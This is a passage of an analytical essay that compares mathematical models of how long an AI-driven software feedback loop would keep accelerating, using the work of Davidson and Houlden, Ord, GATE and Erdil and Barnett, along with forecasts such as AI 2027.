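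Here "reach" is the share of apples low enough for the agent, and each kind of effort is weighted by how quickly it finds apples. Suppose an agent can reach 60% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person for the same money. Agents working alone would stop with 40% of the apples still on the tree. The best plan is to use agents until only about 4% of the original crop is still on the tree and within their reach, then spend the whole budget on people.

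In one example, the returns to agent labour fall sharply although most of the remaining improvements are well within human ability. Cunningham and Shetty cite a March 2026 experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune the training code of a small language model. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes, found about 20 that worked together, and cut the time to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said the gains were real but the work was not groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, the Muon optimizer, a human invention, cut training time by 21%, while the agent contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1% each.

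More capable agents can find improvements that earlier agents couldn't, so each generation has new easy improvements to make. The loop sustains itself if there are enough improvements just beyond the current agents' abilities. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that, in practice, each doubling of the length of task agents can do would have to produce improvements that more than double it again in the next generation.

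People and robots may each have picked four apples but left very different apples on the tree, so equally efficient software could have different returns depending on who improved it. Models in which r depends only on S cannot capture this difference. It matters less after ASARA, because AI that can replace every researcher can reach any idea they can, though even better AI might reach ideas that no person would find. Tadepalli notes that the apple-picking model, for its part, treats AI labour as abundant and leaves out the cost of running it, which is the main subject of the other takeoff models.

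### The missing term in the straight-line model

The difference between rarer and smaller improvements also reveals a mismatch between Davidson and Houlden's verbal definition of r and their code. Under the definition, halving r immediately halves the pace, whereas in the code a lower r affects only how the pace changes over the next doubling.

The two meanings agree under steady exponential growth, as *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) notes, but they differ when r falls. In terms of the search model, the code accounts for improvements getting rarer but not for them getting smaller.

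The missing term can be worked out in four steps. The calculation does not appear in the paper.

1. Let K be cumulative research after duplication. With chips fixed, research adds to K at a rate proportional to S^p.
2. By the definition in words, software doubles r times when raw research input doubles. Under steady growth K doubles p times over the same period, so software doubles r/p times for each doubling of K.
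3. The pace is r/p times the growth rate of K, which makes it proportional to r × S^p / K.
4. When software doubles, S^p grows by a factor of 2^p and K by a factor of 2^(p/r). The pace therefore changes by a factor of 2^(p(1 − 1/r)) × (new r / old r).

The code includes the power of 2 but omits the ratio of the new r to the old one. At r0 = 1.2, the power of 2 alone would raise the pace by 3.5% over the first doubling. But r also falls by 2.7%, so the pace rises by only 0.7%.

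Over many doublings, the missing ratios multiply to r/r0. On the straight line this is 1 − x, the fraction of the distance still to go, which is GATE's brake. **The corrected pace is Davidson and Houlden's pace multiplied by GATE's brake.** Acceleration then ends at

x at the peak = 1 − 1/r0 − 1/(p × L)

If the ceiling is 11 OOMs up (L = 25.3) and p = 0.3, the last term is 0.132. At r0 = 1.2, x is 1 − 0.833 − 0.132 = 0.035, or 0.4 of the 11 OOMs. At r0 = 2.5, x is 1 − 0.4 − 0.132 = 0.468, or 5.2 OOMs.

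The table also includes the power law that stops at the ceiling, with the shrinking size of improvements taken into account:

| r0 | Form | Peak (OOMs) | Return point (OOMs) | Highest pace relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Straight line, as coded | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.12 |
| 1.2 | Straight line, corrected | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.005 |
| 1.2 | Power law that stops at the ceiling | 6.8 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
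| 2.5 | Straight line, as coded | 6.6 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 2.5 | Straight line, corrected | 5.2 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | Power law that stops at the ceiling | 8.0 | 10.6 | 10 |

The correction brings the peak forward by 1/p natural-log units (1.45 OOMs at p = 0.3), wherever the ceiling is. This removes most of the acceleration at r0 = 1.2 and about a fifth of it at r0 = 2.5. It also raises the r0 needed for any acceleration. With p = 0.3 and a ceiling at 11 OOMs, r0 has to be above 1.15, and the share of Davidson and Houlden's draws of r0 that are high enough falls from 58% to 52%.

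The corrected model is equivalent to the original code with a lower starting value, r0, of 1.04 in place of 1.2 or 1.88 in place of 2.5. The original code therefore works if users enter the lower r0. But if research inputs grow steadily, an r0 estimated from historical growth rates measures r as Davidson and Houlden define it in words, so it needs the correction.

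## Toby Ord's model of saturation

In the search models, growth slows because good ideas run out. In a paper published in August 2026, Ord instead starts from the growth curve and asks what shape an explosion takes when it meets a limit. If returns are otherwise constant, r stays almost unchanged in his equation until software is within one or two orders of magnitude of the ceiling. He also describes a second limit, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which could end acceleration much earlier.

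### From logistic growth to a damped explosion

Logistic growth is the S-shaped curve of a population that multiplies freely and then fills its habitat. Its equation is:

rate of change of A = k × A − k × A² / K

Capability A has a proportional growth rate of k × (1 − A/K), where k is the growth rate without any limit and K is the ceiling on capability. When capability is at 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of its unlimited rate. This falls to 90% at a tenth of the ceiling and to 50% at half the ceiling.

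Ord extends this to growth that is faster than exponential. He writes f(A) for the rate of change without a limit and subtracts its own square, divided by a large constant:

rate of change of A = f(A) − f(A)² / K

While f(A) is far below K, the second term is tiny. When f(A) equals K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. K is now a speed rather than a level of A, so A plateaus at the level where f(A) reaches K.

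Power-law diminishing returns never halt growth by themselves, so a model that uses them needs a separate damping term. Ord notes that the model could equally well omit the damping term and let f(A) be the real, messy relationship between capability and progress, which falls to zero at some level of capability.

### Where the peak falls

Ord leaves f(A) general in the damped equation. To compare it with the other models, take f(A) to be the economists' usual power law, a constant times A raised to an exponent. Ord calls this exponent r, but with labour's share included it is related to the returns r as follows:

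Ord's exponent = 1 + p × (1 − 1/r)

At p = 0.3, the exponent is 1.05 when r is 1.2 and 1.18 when r is 2.5. It cannot exceed 1.3 even if ideas never get harder to find, so the squared growth in one of Ord's illustrations is far outside the range considered here.

Ord does not calculate where the pace peaks, but with a power law for f(A) it follows from his equation. Write C for the ceiling and ε for p(1 − 1/r0), as before. Then:

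pace / starting pace = S^ε × (1 − (S/C)^(1+ε))

The first factor is the feedback with constant returns, and the second is the damping. Their product is highest where

(S/C)^(1+ε) = ε / (1 + 2ε)

At r0 = 1.2, the right-hand side is 0.05/1.10, or 0.045. This gives an S/C of 0.053, which is 1.3 OOMs below the ceiling. With the ceiling at 11 OOMs, progress accelerates for 9.7 OOMs, and its pace peaks at 2.9 times the starting value. At r0 = 2.5, the pace peaks at 61 times the starting value, at 10.3 OOMs, which is 0.7 OOMs below the ceiling. The return points are at 10.9 OOMs for r0 = 1.2 and 11.0 OOMs for r0 = 2.5.

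The r that the pace implies shows how late the damping arrives:

| Distance below the ceiling | Growth lost to damping (r0 = 1.2) | Implied r, from 1.2 | Implied r, from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 0.006% | 1.20 | 2.50 |
| 2 OOMs | 0.8% | 1.16 | 2.40 |
| 1 OOM | 9% | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| A factor of 2 | 48% | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Ord's model behaves much like a hard wall, except that progress slows somewhat as software nears the ceiling. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r0 is 1.2, software comes within 1% of the ceiling on about day 687, compared with day 633 with a hard wall. At r0 = 2.5, the slowdown adds only two days.

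As with GATE's brake, software's growth rate peaks at the same distance below the ceiling wherever the ceiling is. But that distance hardly depends on the starting returns, r0. Even with an r0 of 1.01, software would accelerate until it was 2.5 OOMs from the ceiling, though too slightly to notice. On Davidson and Houlden's straight line, acceleration would end after 0.1 OOMs of progress with the same r0.

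The peak comes late because Ord's damping term is a square, which he offers as a possible analogy with logistic growth and does not derive from anything about AI research. He also gives a looser version that allows any damping term that starts near zero and catches up with f(A) at some level. Suppose the damping removes a share (S/C)^m of growth. Ord's square makes m equal to 1 + ε, or 1.05 at r0 = 1.2. If m is 0.25, the peak at r0 = 1.2 moves from 1.3 to 3.1 OOMs below the ceiling. As m shrinks towards zero, with the starting pace held fixed, the damping turns into GATE's brake and the peak moves to 8.7 OOMs below the ceiling. GATE and Ord's square therefore belong to one family of equations and differ in the value of m, which nobody has measured.

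### Which ceiling comes first

Discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that it would end only at the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several places where it could level off:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was stacked against it, and it could not predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The best algorithms on the best hardware could still do more with the energy of a galaxy than with that of a single star.
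- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may get much less out of a chip than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Existing data contain little about some skills, especially those that people cannot put into words.
- **The starting system.** The AI that begins the process may have weaknesses that stop the climb before any of the other limits matter.

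The last kind need not be near an optimum. Ord gives the example of an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the surrounding code that gives a model its tools and instructions. It might find some improvements, but he doubts it would get far while the model stayed the same. A system's growth could also stall because of its own size or complexity. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he suggests that rising complexity might make progress level off even after AI had replaced the full range of human research skills.

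Published estimates may differ partly because they refer to different ceilings. GATE's four or five OOMs are a limit for deep learning, which is only one type of algorithm. Davidson and Houlden's 11 OOMs include learning rules that living tissue cannot carry out, so they come closer to the best that any program could do on the chips. Both estimates could be right. If software met the nearer limit at 4 OOMs, Ord's damping would end acceleration after 2.7 OOMs at r0 = 1.2 and 3.3 at r0 = 2.5. A new type of algorithm might then raise the ceiling and restart the loop. None of the smooth curves for r includes this possibility.

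The data limit is the most disputed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the same research group as Davidson and Houlden's paper, concedes that better software depends on better data and that people cannot supply data of above-human quality. AI would have to make its own, which would slow the explosion. But the article points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, already produces data of superhuman quality, so the explosion need not stop.

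That answer is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at work that can't be scored clearly. In the interview he says an AI learning to run a café by the same method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. But much of AI research does produce a score, such as how well a model predicts text, so software efficiency might keep rising after other abilities had levelled off.

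### The time one trip round the loop takes

Besides the ceiling on how good software can get, Ord describes a limit on how quickly it can get there. The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, as if each small gain in software instantly made every AI researcher more productive. In practice, an improvement has to go through design, testing and often training before it helps anyone find the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics.

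Ord compares the feedback loop in AI research to a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume climbs in steps. These steps are too short for people to notice, and a continuous equation describes them well. In AI research, a step can take seconds for a new scaffold, months for a new way of training models, or decades for a new generation of chip-making machines.

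Generation time, the length of one loop, is different from doubling time. A loop that doubles software in one month has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two. Progress can therefore speed up because each loop takes less time or because each loop improves the software more. Ord shows that capability can become infinite in finite time only if generation times shrink rapidly towards zero.

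Ord thinks it very unlikely that the loops in which AI improves itself could become arbitrarily short. Each kind of loop probably has some minimum time, and the very short ones cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. In Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant, developers can keep shortening their training runs by giving up some software gains, but a minimum time would eventually prevent this. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, also treats time as a separate constraint, since a larger gain in one generation need not make the next arrive sooner.

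### Four phases

What happens once the generation time reaches its floor depends on how much each trip gains. If every trip adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. If every trip improves software by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. An explosion would then go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at the familiar pace.
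2. AI takes over more of the research and the loop gets shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The loop reaches its minimum time, and growth is exponential again at a much higher machine speed.
4. Software nears its ceiling and levels off along a logistic curve.

Acceleration ends with the second phase. The ceiling may still be many orders of magnitude away then, and the returns to research may be as high as before.

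Suppose each trip around the loop doubles software, the first trip takes 30 days, and no trip can take less than 10 days. At r0 = 2.5, the doubling rule shortens each trip by 12%, so trips reach the 10-day floor after about nine doublings, or 2.7 OOMs. Software then doubles every 10 days until it nears the ceiling. Getting there takes about 450 days in all, compared with 253 without the floor. Research is as productive throughout the third phase as it was on the first day, so progress would speed up again if the loop could run faster.

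Anyone who inferred r from the pace would miss this. A steady pace implies an r of exactly 1, so returns would appear to have fallen from 2.5 to 1 and stayed there, whereas with a ceiling they would have kept falling towards zero.

Combining the floor with Ord's damping and an 11-OOM ceiling gives the following points at which acceleration ends:

| Shortest possible trip | r0 = 1.2 (OOMs) | r0 = 2.5 (OOMs) |
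|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 days | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 days | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| No minimum | 9.7 | 10.3 |

With a floor, acceleration ends at a lower software level when returns are higher, because each doubling shortens the loop more and the loop reaches the floor after fewer doublings. At r0 = 1.2, the loop shortens so slowly that the ceiling usually stops the acceleration first. In every row, the return point is within half an order of magnitude of the ceiling, because software keeps improving at its top speed for most of the way.

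Every result in the table assumes that no trip around the feedback loop more than doubles software. The law of motion alone implies that later trips gain more, because a larger AI workforce finds more improvements in the same number of days. In an alternative version, every trip takes exactly 30 days and is carried out by the AI system that the previous trip produced. With r0 = 2.5 and a first trip that doubles software, the sixth trip multiplies it by 4.6 and the tenth by about 760. A fixed generation time rules out infinite growth in this case but barely delays the explosion. Software reaches the ceiling after ten months, less than two months later than with continuous feedback.

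Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which improvements feed back into research after a delay. He defines a reproduction number that, much like r, compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. However much research a developer does, the lead from a small extra improvement can multiply by at most that number per development cycle, which is a 20% increase at 1.2 and a 150% increase at 2.5. Only a shorter cycle can make the lead grow faster in calendar time, but this limit doesn't prevent the gains themselves from getting larger.

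For machine-speed growth to be steady, something has to limit the gain per trip as well as the time. One possible limit is that some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. A thousand times as many researchers could run more experiments in parallel, if they had the chips, but they could not use a result before it came in. A 760-fold improvement in one month would need a long chain of discoveries that build on one another, so some cap on the gain seems likely. Its size is unknown, and a tenfold cap per trip would leave much more room for acceleration than a twofold cap.

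### A straight line on which scale?

The shape of growth also depends on how one measures capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which determines the odds of one player beating another. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and it is often unclear which scale is more natural for AI.

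Davidson and Houlden's decline in r is straight when plotted against the logarithm of software efficiency. One could just as easily draw a straight line against efficiency itself, with the same r0 and the same ceiling. The same choice exists for a brake on the growth rate, where GATE uses the logarithm and logistic growth uses the level. At p = 0.3 with the ceiling 11 OOMs up, acceleration ends at these points:

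| What falls in a straight line | Measured against | Peak at r0 = 1.2 (OOMs) | Peak at r0 = 2.5 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Logarithm of software | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| r | Software level | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Brake on growth | Logarithm of software | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Brake on growth | Software level | 9.7 | 10.2 |

At the lower starting value, changing the scale moves the peak by more than seven orders of magnitude, while switching between lowering r and braking growth moves it by half an order of magnitude. The assumption that returns fall steadily to zero at the ceiling is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

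The logarithm is the natural scale for the feedback because each doubling of AI research labour strengthens the loop by the same percentage, whether the workforce is large or small. That doesn't explain why returns should fall by the same amount with each doubling. The search models provide a reason near the ceiling, but the two scales agree there anyway, because the last few per cent look much the same in logarithms as in levels. The scales differ over the many orders of magnitude below, where the peak might be.

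In Burtsev's model, the way returns fall near the limit depends on the choice of scale, which is easy to overlook. He measures capability by the logarithm of the fall in the cost of a fixed set of tasks and puts a finite frontier on that scale. If the feedback has constant strength, his reproduction number falls linearly to zero, just as r does in Davidson and Houlden's code. He calls the scale a local coordinate, not a universal measure of intelligence, and does not present the frontier as a final ceiling.

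Some measures of performance have no ceiling. Ord discusses the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which somewhat resembles METR's time horizon. If each doubling of cumulative research halves the rate of mistakes, the average time between mistakes doubles, so returns on that measure stay at 1 indefinitely. Meanwhile, the share of tasks done correctly approaches 100%, and returns on that measure fall to zero.

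## The same starting values under each form

The table shows the results for each form described so far, using the same inputs: a ceiling 11 OOMs above the starting software, p = 0.3, and an r0 of either 1.2 or 2.5.

| Form | r0 = 1.2: peak (OOMs) | Return point (OOMs) | Highest pace | r0 = 2.5: peak (OOMs) | Return point (OOMs) | Highest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, corrected | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.005 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
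| Straight line, as coded | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.12 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| GATE's brake | 2.3 | 4.3 | 1.03 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Power law that stops at the ceiling | 6.8 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 10 |
| Ord's damping | 9.7 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 61 |
| Hard wall | 11 | 11 | 3.5 | 11 | 11 | 95 |
| Constant returns, no ceiling | None | None | No limit | None | None | No limit |

The highest pace is given as a multiple of the pace on the day the loop starts. "Corrected" means the straight line also allows for improvements getting smaller, which Davidson and Houlden's code leaves out.

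With starting returns of r0 = 1.2 and the same ceiling, the loop accelerates for anywhere from 0.4 to 11 OOMs, depending on the form. Software might improve by a factor of about 2.4 before acceleration ends, or by a factor of a hundred billion. At r0 = 2.5, the range is 5.2 to 11 OOMs.

### Why the form matters most just above 1

Every form with a ceiling sets r to zero there, but the forms differ in how early the decline begins. Starting from 1.2, r has to lose only a sixth of its value before acceleration ends. That takes 1.8 OOMs on Davidson and Houlden's straight line and 9.7 OOMs with Ord's damping.

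An r of 2.5 has to lose 60% of its value. That takes most of the distance on any of these curves, so they have less room to disagree. The peaks at other starting values follow the same pattern:

| Form | r0 = 1.05 | r0 = 1.5 | r0 = 1.9 | r0 = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, corrected | No acceleration | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Straight line, as coded | 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| GATE's brake | No acceleration | 6.7 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
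| Power law that stops at the ceiling | 5.4 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Ord's damping | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Hard wall | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

At a starting value of 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, the highest and lowest peaks across the forms are still 4.5 OOMs apart. That gap is less than half as large as the gap at 1.2.

A better estimate of r0 is very useful under some forms but almost useless under others. Raising r0 from 1.2 to 1.5 adds 4.3 orders of magnitude of acceleration with GATE's brake and nearly 2 on the straight line, but only 0.3 with Ord's damping and none with a hard wall.

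Part of the spread at r = 1.2 arises because GATE's brake and the corrected straight line start slowing progress on the first day. If a modeller gave every form the same initial acceleration that the original code has at r = 1.2, the corrected straight line would peak at 1.8 OOMs and GATE's brake at 6.1, and the full range would still run from 1.8 to 11. So an observer who measured the initial acceleration perfectly could be wrong by a factor of six about how many OOMs it lasts.

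### Moving the ceiling from 11 to 16 OOMs

Sixteen OOMs is the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling. Putting it there, with everything else unchanged, gives:

| Form | r0 = 1.2: peak (OOMs) | Highest pace | r0 = 2.5: peak (OOMs) | Highest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, corrected | 1.2 | 1.03 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Straight line, as coded | 2.7 | 1.18 | 9.6 | 13 |
| GATE's brake | 7.3 | 1.26 | 13.6 | 42 |
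| Power law that stops at the ceiling | 11.8 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 73 |
| Ord's damping | 14.7 | 5.2 | 15.3 | 480 |
| Hard wall | 16 | 6.3 | 16 | 760 |

On both straight lines, the five extra OOMs of room add only 0.8 OOMs of acceleration at r0 = 1.2 and 3.0 at r0 = 2.5. Because r declines over the whole distance to the ceiling, a higher ceiling makes it fall more gradually but doesn't delay the start of the decline.

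Under the other four forms, five extra OOMs of room add about five OOMs of acceleration. The slowdown in these forms depends on the distance left to the ceiling, so it happens over the same final stretch wherever the ceiling is. For GATE's brake at r0 = 1.2, that stretch takes up most of the path when the ceiling is at 11 OOMs and about half when it is at 16.

The highest pace is even more sensitive. At r0 = 2.5, the higher ceiling roughly doubles it on the straight line and multiplies it by eight with a hard wall. This matters because the ceiling is the input Davidson and Houlden know least about. If returns fall in a straight line, a forecaster with r0 near 1 can be badly wrong about the ceiling and still roughly right about where acceleration ends, but if returns hold up until late, a five-OOM error in the ceiling moves that estimate by five OOMs.

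### How far and how fast

On the straight line, the loop at r0 = 1.2 speeds up by only 12% before it slows. That 12% comes on top of the eightfold jump from full automation in Davidson and Houlden's median case, which cuts the doubling time from three months to about 11 days.

At the return point, 3.5 OOMs up, software is still improving eight times as fast as it did before ASARA. It slows to its old speed only after gaining 7.5 OOMs. The next table gives the point where this happens under each form and how many OOMs software gains in the first year.

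| Form | Back to pre-ASARA speed, r0 = 1.2 (OOMs) | Gained in one year, r0 = 1.2 (OOMs) | Gained in one year, r0 = 2.5 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, corrected | 6.5 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| Straight line, as coded | 7.5 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| GATE's brake | 10.6 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Power law that stops at the ceiling | 10.6 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Ord's damping | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Hard wall | 11 | 11 | 11 |

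The peaks at r0 = 1.2 differ by a factor of nearly 30, but the gains over a year differ by less than a factor of two. The size of the initial jump therefore matters more than the shape of the decline for predicting how capable AI will be a year after full automation. If the jump were two, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, instead of eight, every stage would take four times as long.

The feedback can even reduce total progress over the year. If software had kept its starting pace, it would have gained 9.6 OOMs in the year. The straight-line loop at r0 = 1.2 gains 6.9, because it spends only the first part of the year above its starting pace and most of the rest well below it.

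At recent rates, 6.9 OOMs is 5.7 years of software progress, or a little under three years of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden's simulations typically produced a similar result, about three years of AI progress in one year. Most of the progress here comes from the jump rather than from acceleration.

### Four forecasts on one scale

Published forecasts of how far the software loop will go differ by a factor of ten or more. Near the low end, Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that the loop will probably fizzle out before efficiency improves by one order of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cite that view but disagree, predicting that the loop will probably last for "at least several orders of magnitude".

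Ryan Greenblatt's estimate lies between these two. He gives roughly even odds that a software-only singularity is feasible, meaning that growth keeps accelerating until effective compute is more than 500 times (2.7 orders of magnitude) above trend. He gives this estimate while discussing a post he wrote with Mallen about whether AI could become able to take over before it has greatly expanded chip production.

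The scenario *AI 2027* is faster, with AI going from superhuman coding to superintelligent AI research in eight months. In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden estimate that this is about six years of AI progress, or six orders of magnitude of effective compute. AI reaches superintelligence in every field five months later, which they estimate is perhaps four more years of progress. They give the intelligence explosion about a 20% chance of being faster than *AI 2027*'s median forecast, and they call the whole comparison very rough.

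These forecasts count OOMs of training efficiency or effective compute, each worth two OOMs of research labour, so in this comparison the ceiling is 11 OOMs up in training efficiency and 22 up in research labour. With p = 0.3 and an eightfold jump at the start, each forecast needs roughly the following r0:

| Forecast | Hard wall or Ord's damping | GATE's brake | Straight line, as coded | Straight line, corrected |
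|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett: acceleration ends within 1 OOM | Below 1 | Below 1.1 | Below 1.1 | Below 1.2 |
| Greenblatt: acceleration lasts over 2.7 OOMs | Above 1 | Above 1.1 | Above 1.3 | Above 1.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden: acceleration lasts at least 3 OOMs | Above 1 | Above 1.1 | Above 1.4 | Above 1.5 |
| *AI 2027*: 6 OOMs in 8 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| *AI 2027*: 10 OOMs in 13 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

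Davidson and Houlden's median r0 of 1.2 is too low for acceleration to last several OOMs on their straight line. With the ceiling at its median, only about 44% of their draws of r0 are high enough. Their prediction fits better if "last" means that progress stays at least as fast as on the first day. For that to hold over three OOMs, r0 must be at least about 1.17, and 51% of the draws are higher. So their disagreement with Erdil and Barnett is partly about when an explosion counts as over. When the straight-line loop stops accelerating, it has made less than a third of the progress it will make before slowing to the old human pace.

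Greenblatt's even odds are consistent with the same draws. 58% of them are high enough for 2.7 OOMs of acceleration with a hard wall, 54% with GATE's brake, 45% on the straight line and 41% on the corrected one. He derived his estimate separately, from recent growth in algorithms, labour and chips. Like Davidson and Houlden, he multiplies labour and compute together, but he sets labour's share at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

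*AI 2027* depends most on the form of the decline, at least in its final months. Its first eight months need only fairly favourable returns, but the next five take software to within one OOM of the ceiling, where a straight-line decline has removed nine tenths of r. Getting that close requires an r0 of 2.2 under a straight-line decline, but barely above 1 under a hard wall. In about 40% of Davidson and Houlden's draws, the ceiling is within 10 OOMs of ASARA, which is too near for the scenario to work at any r0.

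The scenario's own takeoff model had favourable returns that did not decline. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. This corresponds to a constant r of about 2.1. That value is more than enough for the first eight months under every form in the table, but just short of what is needed under the straight line for all thirteen.

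The scenario's authors have since become less confident. Only 17% of the simulations in their newer model speed up as sharply as *AI 2027* did. (Their estimate in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress is running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed concerns the years before full automation, so it is no guide to how returns behave afterwards.)

### When experiments run out first

Erdil and Barnett think the loop will run short of chips for experiments while there are still plenty of improvements left to find. Their argument doesn't involve a ceiling on software, so their forecast doesn't depend on an r0 very close to 1, even though the table makes it look that way.

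Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume, labour's share in research stays the same however much labour there is. Below 1, labour matters less as it becomes more plentiful, because researchers spend more of their time waiting for results.

Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They say this is already low enough to stop the loop within an order of magnitude.

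A rough calculation supports them. Suppose labour starts with half the share in research, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, and the elasticity is 0.7. Even infinite labour then multiplies the research input by only five. With λ and β held constant and no ceiling anywhere in the equations, the loop does this:

| r0 | Peak (OOMs of research labour) | Return point (OOMs) | Highest pace relative to the start |
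|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.02 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The peak at r0 = 2.5 comes after 0.7 OOMs when measured in training efficiency, so Erdil and Barnett's forecast holds at both starting values. Raising r0 from 1.2 to 2.5 adds about one OOM of acceleration, while raising the ceiling from 11 OOMs to 16 adds none.

Anyone who tracked only r would see it fall early and steeply, and might mistake a shortage of experiments for software nearing its limit. More chips would relieve a shortage of experiments and let acceleration resume, but they would not make software more efficient if it had already reached its limit. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up chip production eventually, but only once it has spread through the semiconductor supply chain and probably much of the wider economy.

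Their evidence for a low elasticity is thin, as they admit. They point out that, of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress. This suggests that experiments matter, but it isn't evidence that labour can't replace them. They also note that decades of better programming tools brought no explosion in research. This history is weak evidence about a world in which AI does all the research, including choosing which experiments to run. They don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

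*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity directly from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used more of it per employee, and the strength of that response gives the elasticity. One estimate was 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute, but a second estimate gave the opposite answer.

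Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments that could be run at nearly the size of the leading models. Those may be the experiments that matter, and they have required more compute as the models have grown. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

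Both estimates rest on the same 27 data points, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio has changed a lot, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of those experiments constant.

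The elasticity matters more than the form of the ceiling. At an elasticity of 2.58, labour's share would grow as AI researchers multiplied, so r would at first rise, from 1.2 to about 1.9 after one OOM. It would continue towards 2.4 until the approaching ceiling pulled it down. At an elasticity of zero, with labour already waiting for experiments, the loop would not start.

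## What evidence could show which form is right

The forms differ most near the ceiling, but some of them also differ over the next few OOMs. Davidson and Houlden put today's returns at 1.7 and today's software about 10 OOMs below its limits. They expect another three OOMs before AI takes over all AI research. With p = 0.3, that much progress would change r as follows:

| Form | r after three OOMs, from 1.7 |
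|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.19 |
| Log-normal ideas, no ceiling | 1.31 |
| GATE's brake | 1.54 |
| Power law that stops at the ceiling | 1.63 |
| Ord's damping or a hard wall | 1.70 |

(The log-normal row assumes that software is now 10 OOMs above a typical idea.)

Under the straight line, r falls by 0.17 per OOM, starting now. Under Ord's damping, r barely falls until software is within about two OOMs of the ceiling. A clear fall in r over the next few years would count against Ord's damping, but it would not prove that a ceiling exists, because log-normal ideas produce a similar fall without one. A flat r would count against the straight line, unless the ceiling is much more than 10 OOMs away. If it were 30 OOMs away, r would fall by only 0.06 per OOM under the straight line.

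### The published estimates

Published estimates of the returns give one average value for a whole period. Most of them measure λ/β, with no discount for fixed chips.

The best data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues followed Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They converted each gain in its rating into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. With about 255 data points, they estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times as much. That shortcut works only when both grow steadily, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

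For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for software progress, the average rate. They counted the authors publishing in each field and used Bayesian inference, starting from a very wide range of possible values and narrowing it to fit the data. Ho and Whitfill used a similar method for AI but counted papers instead of authors. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

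The last column of the table takes each estimate as r0 and applies the straight line, with the ceiling 11 OOMs up.

| Field | Source | Estimate (90% interval) | Acceleration ends after (OOMs) |
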